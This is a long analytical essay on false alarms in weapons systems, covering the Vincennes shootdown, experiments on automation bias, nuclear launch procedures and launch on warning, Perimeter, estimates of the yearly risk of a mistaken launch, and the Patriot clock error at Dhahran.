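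The petty officer's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The tapes record a continuous climb from take-off until the missiles struck at 13,500 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats also had the altitude on his console, but he passed on the reports without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and looking at the large screens, which could not display altitude in real time.

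The investigation brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how trained people could report the opposite of what was on their screens. One of them suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that do not fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and a battle was already under way.

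They also had reasons to expect an airliner. The region's control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July, more than ten an hour. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, and the investigators found no record of F-14s dropping bombs on ships. A careful officer would have weighed this evidence against the battle and the aircraft's failure to answer. Even in hindsight, the right conclusion is not obvious, but the aircraft's steady climb should have counted for a lot, since an aircraft about to attack a ship is more likely to descend.

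The crew's agreement made the error more convincing. Three other people on watch supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached it independently. If they had only heard it from him, Rogers had one piece of evidence rather than four. The F-14 label also came from a single source, a momentary reading that nobody obtained again.

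Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have determined the decision. He argued that with so little time and the aircraft coming directly at him, Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile even without the F-14 label. Both men agreed that Rogers, who had less than a minute for the final decision, had acted reasonably on what he knew.

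The false account of the aircraft persisted after the engagement. Crowe first told the press that it had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that officials then announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

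*Vincennes* has since become an example of people wrongly rejecting a computer's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation does not support that claim. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this themselves. The crew seem to have believed whatever fitted the attack they expected, since they ignored correct altitude data but accepted a stray transponder code from another piece of equipment.

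### Experiments on automation bias

The Petrov and *Vincennes* incidents are famous because of what was at stake, so they are poor evidence of how often people defer to a machine. Psychologists have tried to measure this in experiments. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. It can lead to errors of *commission*, when someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of *omission*, when someone misses an event because the machine gave no alert.

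*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events.

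Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without one missed 0.18. The aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted on another six occasions. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

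Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, wrote that the result should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with about 84 for the students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The aid is worth using if every event matters equally, but a missile-warning officer cannot make up for accepting one false attack by handling eleven routine detections correctly.

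The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although a correlation cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, requiring students to verify every instruction, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference. Students who were told about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the result for pairs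 is weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check.

The students worked for course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Airline pilots are a better comparison, and Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested some in simulated flights where the automation could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions, some pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there. Similarly, the crew of *Vincennes* still reported after the engagement that the aircraft had been descending.

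Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several different mechanisms may be at work and training does not address them all. Bayes's rule supports this argument for errors of omission, which need not come from laziness. If an alerting system catches 94 per cent of problems, the absence of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong, so a busy person has some reason to look less often. This is sensible on average, but the person will still miss most of the problems that the machine misses.

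*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) used a military task and a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing.

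People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little learning leading to overconfidence. The pattern is plausible, but the experimenters could not assign people's knowledge of AI at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain it.

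The figures also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right; guessing would give an average of 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

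In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. On the easier rounds, a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI.

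This is encouraging for armed forces, but military training may not be the reason. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and lived in nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large difference. The cadets changed their answers less often whatever the advice, so they may just be more stubborn, which would lead them to resist good advice as well as bad.

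Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice on about 45 per cent of the easier trials. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice. The figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials in the comparison is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the comparison may include all of them. If it does, participants who had already given the right answer, and so had nothing to change, would count as rejecting the advice.

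The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a source described as having "undergone extensive testing" as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Trusting the tested source more is right if the description is accurate, but the cadets had only the experimenters' word for it, just as an officer usually has only the supplier's word for a new warning system.

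### When a human check catches an error

A person can correct a computer's error only with evidence that the error has not affected. Strategic Air Command had such evidence in 1980 because the satellites sent it data directly. Petrov had less of it and relied mainly on his knowledge of how an attack should look. On *Vincennes* the evidence was on the consoles, but the officer who needed it relied on what his colleagues told him. He testified that the data meant nothing to him because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Adding more people to a control room will not fix this problem if they all rely on the same report. One of them must have the job of checking the original sensor reading.

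The check also has to fit into the time available. *Vincennes* had seven minutes from detection to the decision to fire, but Rogers heard about the threat only in the last four and spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. After the shooting, Crowe recommended showing the vital data on the large screens, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display would help more than telling officers to be careful, since a captain can read an upward arrow in a second, but it would not help when a check takes longer than the weapon takes to arrive.

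Training has a mixed record. Warning students about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Training can even create the expectation that misleads people, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* were briefed to look out for F-14s. Petrov had also been trained to expect something specific, that a real attack would be huge, but in his case the expectation happened to help.

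An officer must also be able to disagree without ruining his career. Petrov said that his superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm. He believed they did not reward him because they would then have had to punish the influential scientists responsible for the faulty system. His account is one-sided, but the incentive he described is real. An officer who passes on a false alarm has followed the procedure and can blame the equipment, but one who holds back a true alarm can blame only himself. Allowing officers to report doubt, with a rough probability, would make it less risky for them to be honest.

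As equipment improves, people find it harder to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If engineers improved the imaginary warning system a hundredfold, it would give one false alarm in a million hours, or one every 114 years. In a quiet period, about 91 per cent of alarms would still be false, but no officer on duty would ever have seen a false one. Exercises can give officers that experience, provided that the simulated attacks are kept off live screens, where they appeared by mistake in November 1979.

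## How a false alarm could become a launch

An American officer who mistakes a false alarm for a real attack cannot fire a missile by himself. He has to convince more senior officers, someone has to brief the President, and the President has to send an order that missile crews accept as genuine. Any of these people might stop the process, but after the President decides, hardly anyone is in a position to notice that the evidence is wrong.

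### From the warning centre to the President

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the American warning conferences as a series of escalating steps. A report from one sensor is enough for a missile display conference, but a threat assessment conference requires confirmation from a second kind of sensor. NORAD then declares high or low confidence that the attack is real. In normal times it declares high confidence only if more than one ground radar has confirmed the satellite's report, and only high confidence leads to a missile attack conference with the President.

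In practice, officers have been less orderly. On 3 June 1980, for example, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference although no sensor had detected anything. No American alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference, but Barrett and colleagues count one Russian alarm as roughly equivalent. In January 1995, a scientific rocket launched from Norway looked at first like a Trident missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response before deciding against it.

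In a crisis, it can take less evidence from sensors to conclude that an attack is under way. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quotes Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, on how NORAD weighed its evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, which is the intelligence services' view of whether an enemy is likely to attack. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. If the intelligence services already expected an attack, one false satellite reading could be enough to reach that level.

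NORAD also feared sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it would have treated a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack. A broken radar could then have counted as evidence of missiles. Russian procedures seem to loosen in a similar way. A Russian attack signal can rest on radar data alone, although the radars may then need to track the object for longer and meet stricter criteria.

Counting a crisis as evidence makes some sense. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Bayes's rule, the chance of an attack was about 91 per cent after either one alarm in a crisis or two in peacetime. But nobody can measure how much a crisis raises the odds, and an intelligence service can misjudge an enemy for months. Even if the 91 per cent were right, a President who launched on that basis would have about a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

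The President can order a launch without the agreement of Congress, the Secretary of Defense or any general. He proves his identity with codes on a card that he is supposed to carry, and the Pentagon's command post turns his choice into an emergency action message. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, and the order is valid if they match.

### Two keys and coded locks

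Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon or its launch equipment. Each person must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers authenticate the message and then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate. A prompt launch also requires a second centre to send the same command, so two officers who conspired would need help from another crew.

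A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents a weapon from working until someone enters a code, which higher commanders keep from the crew. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops held some of the weapons.

Strategic Air Command worried more that a lock might prevent a proper launch. Blair said that it had set the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros in the 1970s, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair had served in a launch centre and the Air Force has the records, but nobody has published a document that settles the matter.

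These safeguards protect against a thief, a deranged officer or a general acting on his own. They verify who sent an order but not his reasons for sending it. A President who believes a false alarm sends the same message, with the same codes, as one responding to a real attack. Both officers authenticate the message correctly and turn their switches. They have no radar screen to consult, and the Air Force trains them to carry out valid orders quickly.

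One trainee, Major Harold Hering, asked his instructors in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and later discharged him. He could also have asked how he could know that the President had accurate information. The Air Force had a reason for not answering, since crews who investigated each order would be slow and an enemy might count on their hesitation.

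Michael Wallace, a Canadian political scientist who studied accidental war, thought the locks on nuclear weapons worked well in peacetime. He told Peace Magazine in 1986 that there were too many locks for a rogue crew to start a full exchange, but that "during a crisis, they take the locks off". In Europe, he said, commanders planned to release the codes early, which would let every tactical commander along the front use nuclear weapons. He also said that more than 6,900 Americans had lost access to nuclear weapons in eighteen months because of drug use, serious crime, alcoholism or mental illness. That figure is alarming, but it also shows that the screening was catching people, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people kept their access.

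### Whether to launch on warning

Launching on warning may save the missiles in silos, but leaders give up the chance to wait and see whether anything explodes. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two forms of the policy. In the riskier form, leaders may launch when only one kind of sensor indicates an attack. The more cautious form, which the researchers call "launch under attack", requires indications from both satellites and radars. The researchers assume that the United States and Russia follow the cautious form in quiet times and the riskier form in a crisis, though they admit that specialists dispute this.

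Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes about five minutes. For an attack by land-based missiles, the model's best guesses give an American President about 20 minutes to decide with one kind of sensor and 15 with two. They give a Russian President about 16 minutes with one and 11 with two. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine, the Russian President has almost no time under either rule, and the American President has about three minutes under the riskier rule of relying on one kind of sensor.

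Supporters of the option argue that it helps deter an attack. Russia knows where the American silos are, but it has less to gain by attacking them if the missiles might leave before its warheads arrive. The option also helps if an enemy tries to kill the country's leaders or cut their communications in the first minutes. Supporters also have a good argument against simply taking the missiles off alert. In a crisis both countries would want to put them back on alert, and each might see the other's preparations as the start of an attack. Barrett and colleagues say that the difficulty of verifying alert status is a major reason governments have not adopted several such proposals.

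Opponents of keeping missiles ready to launch think the practice is very dangerous and has little benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping hundreds of weapons in this state has no appreciable benefit for national security. Leaders would have minutes to act, using data from error-prone radars and satellites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea that Russia cannot reliably find, and they could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed.

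For the United States, the opponents have the better case, because the submarines already provide most of the deterrence that the silos are meant to add. Russia depends more on land-based missiles and has kept fewer submarines at sea, so a Russian general has more reason to fear losing his forces. A mistaken Russian launch would hit American cities, so the United States has an interest in how much time a Russian President has to decide. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), Barrett's RAND Corporation paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* recommended that the United States consider visible, reasonable changes to its own forces to make them less threatening to Russia's ability to retaliate.

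The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States could launch during a nuclear attack but did not rely on doing so. The Russian doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use. It also lists reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. This addition means the warning system has to assess more kinds of objects, some of which may carry conventional explosives.

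China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. In its December 2025 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon described China's growing ability to make an "early warning counterstrike", which is much the same as launch on warning. It estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and that its satellites could detect a launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. These are an adversary's estimates, but if they are right, a false alarm could lead China to launch first despite its promise, believing that it was retaliating.

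### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists, backed the suit. A district court dismissed it in July 1984, and Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued his appeal a year later. The transcript is in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

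The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Johnson argued that a launch in peacetime on an electronic warning would start one before Congress could meet. The Constitution also makes the President commander in chief, and he argued that a President who adopted a policy of launching on such warnings had unlawfully handed his judgement to a computer. Brisson conceded that approval by Congress would answer the argument about declaring war. The argument about the computer would remain, because in Johnson's view Congress could not authorize a machine to exercise the President's discretion.

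John Penrose, for the government, argued that the Constitution left military and diplomatic questions of this sort to the President and Congress. He declined to defend the policy on its merits, saying the issue was not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to black Americans. When one judge asked whether launching nuclear missiles would count as limited military action, Penrose said it would be limited in time. The judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

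The judges also asked Brisson difficult questions. One asked whether the President would have had to summon Congress before sending fighters against bombers approaching Pearl Harbor, and Penrose said no. Another pressed her on whether the government had adopted launch on warning. She answered that it had openly threatened to adopt the policy and that the capability existed, but conceded that the complaint might need to be amended to say so.

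The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the district court had dismissed the suit because it thought the case raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, finding no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning. A ruling would therefore have been advice about a hypothetical case, which federal courts may not give. A California resident later brought another appeal about the policy to the same court, and Judge Beezer wrote the opinion in 1988. No American court has ruled on whether the policy is constitutional.

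The appeals court's reasoning left Johnson with no way to prove his case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that governments may deliberately keep their launch policies vague to complicate an enemy's plans. If they do, the best evidence that a policy exists would be an actual launch, so a citizen could not prove it beforehand.

Johnson's claim about computers is weaker if taken literally, because he produced no evidence that an American computer could launch a missile without a person, and the two-person rule suggests that it could not. Wallace made a better version of the claim in his interview, saying that in a crisis a human in the loop would only be "watching screens go berserk", and that a person following a standard procedure with a minute to decide does no better than software. That may be true of a President who has only a summary to go on, but it was not true of the officers who checked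 the sensors in November 1979.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The public account comes mainly from a few retired officers, above all Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet command links, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the American journalist David Hoffman. By these accounts, Soviet forces tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service early in 1985.

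On this account, Perimeter normally stays inactive. In a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff switch it on. It can then lead to a launch only if instruments that measure light, radiation and ground shocks detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff fail. Authority then passes to a few duty officers in a deeply buried bunker. If they decide to retaliate, they launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

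The main dispute is over the human role. Yarynich insisted that the officers in the bunker had to act for a launch to happen. In 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the rocket forces, described to an American interviewer a system that could launch the missiles automatically. Soviet designers seem to have considered a fully automatic version, which may explain the disagreement, but the technical documents that could settle it are still secret. Yarynich's account is more detailed, and he knew the equipment. Even if he was right, the officers would be alone in a bunker with a machine indicating that their country had been destroyed, and they would have few ways to check.

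Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much of Perimeter works today, although Russian officials have mentioned it in public. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. In July 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it by its nickname, the Dead Hand, during an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded that he had moved two submarines.

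Perimeter may make a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that leaders who know retaliation is certain can wait when a doubtful warning arrives. Wallace made the same argument for secure American command posts, which would allow an official to say that the country could wait and see. A false radar report also could not trigger Perimeter, because the system needs actual explosions. But if terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in Moscow while Perimeter was active, the explosion might also cut the links to the General Staff, which would meet both of the system's conditions without any American attack. In its summary of Barrett's paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute advises the United States to try to make Russia less likely to activate the system.

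### Calculating the yearly chance

A simple formula gives the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, provided that the answer is small:

yearly chance ≈ serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm is unresolved at the deadline × chance that the leader then launches

The deadline is the last moment a leader could launch before the supposed attack arrived. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers resolve false alarms at a constant average rate. If officers take *y* minutes on average and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). The next table applies this formula with an average of 3.5 minutes, the model's most likely figure, and the decision times for one kind of sensor.

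| Supposed attack | Minutes to decide | Chance the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, against the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, against Russia | 16 | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, against the United States | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, against Russia | About 0 | Almost 100% |

A false report of a nearby submarine launch is therefore far more dangerous than a false report of a launch from the other side of the world. The exact percentages are less reliable, because an alarm that nobody can explain after two minutes may still be unexplained after an hour.

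Multiplying yearly averages can also mislead, because the risks all rise together in a crisis. The figures in the next table are illustrative and describe no real country. They assume a three-week crisis about once every sixty years, or about a thousandth of the time.

| Illustrative input | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Serious false alarms, as a yearly rate | 1 | 10 |
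| Chance unresolved at the deadline | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the leader then launches | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the yearly chance | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The total probability is about one in 500 a year, and crises account for nearly all of it. If leaders in a crisis launched only one time in twenty, the total would fall to about one in 5,000. No test or alarm record can determine how often they would launch, because no leader has ever received such an alarm in such a crisis.

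Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated only part of this product. They built a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence and ran it with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises occur, so their result is not a yearly chance of war.

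The figure of one half is higher than the record of serious alarms would suggest. If a lengthy crisis lasts 30 days, the figure implies about eight severe alarms a year, but American officers held only two threat assessment conferences in 1979. Wallace and colleagues probably reached it by including lesser alarms that officers might not clear up in time. Barrett and colleagues, citing Wallace and colleagues, also included lesser alarms for crises.

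The 2013 model covers the whole chain, for both countries. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must happen together and adds the rates of events that are alternatives. Barrett and colleagues did not know the right values, so they gave most inputs a range. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the yearly chance of the disaster, and repeated this 10,000 times.

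| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Counts of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | NORAD records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches in quiet times | One in three on average | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
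| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The last two rows are close to guesses. For an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, the model starts with every probability equally likely and then applies Bayes's rule, which gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2). The Norwegian rocket was one opportunity, so the average chance that a leader launches in quiet times is a third. With no opportunities, the average is a half. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a reader could mistake these figures for evidence of how presidents would act.

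Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a mistaken launch at 2 per cent on average, with a median of 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in quiet times, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

A rough check on the crisis half gives a similar answer. The average chance of a crisis in the model is about 2.7 per cent a year. If every crisis produced one unresolved alarm and the leader launched half the time, the result would be 1.3 per cent. The model has more steps than this, so the match is partly luck. The check still shows how much the answer can depend on two uncertain inputs, the frequency of crises and the behaviour of leaders.

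The historical record is little help in narrowing the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken nuclear war would, with 95 per cent confidence, rule out only a yearly chance above 8 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those years safely was 47 per cent, and at 0.02 per cent it was over 99 per cent. Their figures resemble an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes, but they took their crisis rate from him, so the two estimates are not independent. Hellman acknowledges in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power stations and spaceflight are difficult to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

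In the model, halving the rate of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because a country that has survived fewer alarms has less evidence that its officers handle them well. This is sound reasoning about what an analyst knows, but fixing half of the faults would not make officers any worse at judging the remaining alarms.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median yearly chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If only one country kept its submarines away, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also tested a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, to take missiles off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. With both countries off alert half the time, the risk fell by about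 half. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that missiles off alert cannot launch by mistake. The submarine result is more informative because it comes from the extra minutes for clearing up an alarm. However, a country could exploit the submarine agreement to prepare a surprise attack at close range.

### Sagan and the high-reliability researchers

Fault trees include only the failures that somebody has thought of. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argued that the dangerous failures are often combinations that nobody had anticipated. He drew on *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow thought that a technical system would have serious accidents sooner or later, even with careful staff, if it was both complex, so that its parts affected one another in ways the designers did not plan, and tightly coupled, so that one failure led to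 the next before anyone could step in.

Sagan found many such combinations in the history of American nuclear forces. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

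The Tampa alarm does not fully support either side of the argument about odds. Wallace told Peace Magazine of a feeling that one serious false alarm during the Cuban crisis would have meant war, yet this one did not lead to war. But the predicted time of impact came before anyone had explained the report, so the lack of a response was not due to careful checking. A single missile was also a poor reason for a full retaliation, and the United States had fewer ways to launch quickly in 1962 than it had later.

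Sagan was especially doubtful about *redundancy*, meaning backups and duplicate checks. Backups add parts that can interact, they can hide a fault until a second one appears, and people may relax because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. NORAD's line-check message of 1980 fits his argument well. He also thought that military organizations learned poorly from accidents because officers had reasons to protect their units and careers.

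A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had meanwhile studied organizations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and a nuclear power station. In these *high-reliability organizations*, leaders put safety first, staff train constantly and report small mistakes, and several people check the same thing. Junior people can also stop an operation, as when a sailor who sees something wrong on a carrier's deck halts a landing.

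La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". He complained that Sagan had turned a description of how some organizations work into a theory that good organizations can prevent every accident, which the Berkeley group had never claimed. With that correction, the two views are closer than they first appear, because both accept that people can make a dangerous system safer but not perfectly safe.

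The Berkeley group and Sagan disagree about how far experience with ordinary failures prepares people for rare ones. Warning crews deal with unexplained detections every day, which gives them the practice the Berkeley group considered important. In 1979 and 1980 their direct lines to the sensors helped them catch errors quickly, which is evidence that redundancy can work. But presidents have seldom taken part in exercises, and nobody has practised judging a false alarm while real missiles were flying in a conventional war. Sagan's argument is more convincing for that situation.

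The fact that no mistaken nuclear launch has happened does not prove either view. It would help to know whether serious false alarms have become rarer as crews and engineers learned from earlier ones, but according to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has released no figures on them since the mid-1980s.

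## Weapons that fired wrongly or failed to fire

Conventional weapons, unlike nuclear missiles, have fired by mistake and killed people. Many of these weapons depend on computers to identify, track or engage targets, often within a minute. In several cases where such a weapon went wrong, investigators have found that broken parts and human mistakes mattered at least as much as the computer program.

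| Case | Program | Equipment | People | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 (no shot) | Clock error that grew with running time | Computer of limited precision | Vague advice on how long to run it | Whether a shot would have worked |
| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | Definition of a hostile missile too broad | Aircraft's identification signal failed | Training to fire early and trust the system | How much each factor mattered |
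| Patriot and US F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Radar interference | An order that led to automatic firing | What the order was |
| Anti-aircraft gun, South Africa, 2007 | No fault established | Broken pin, on the official account | Soldiers within the gun's reach | Whether a computer was aiming the gun |
| BrahMos missile, India, 2022 | No fault disclosed | Connectors left attached | Three officers dismissed | Why the safeguards allowed a launch |

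### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriots, the Army's mobile air-defence missiles, was protecting the air base at Dhahran, but nobody fired an interceptor. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the battery's failure to the way its computer handled time.

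After a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the program predicts where the object should be a moment later. It then processes radar data only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears there, the program treats it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

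The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program had to convert the count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary. It becomes 0.000110011001100..., with the last four digits repeating forever, just as one third becomes 0.333... in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, which made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. Over a hundred hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, that error adds up to about 0.34 seconds.

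| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These figures from GAO imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 1,680 metres per second, at which the shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres. The difference has no practical importance, because a Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half its size. That took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

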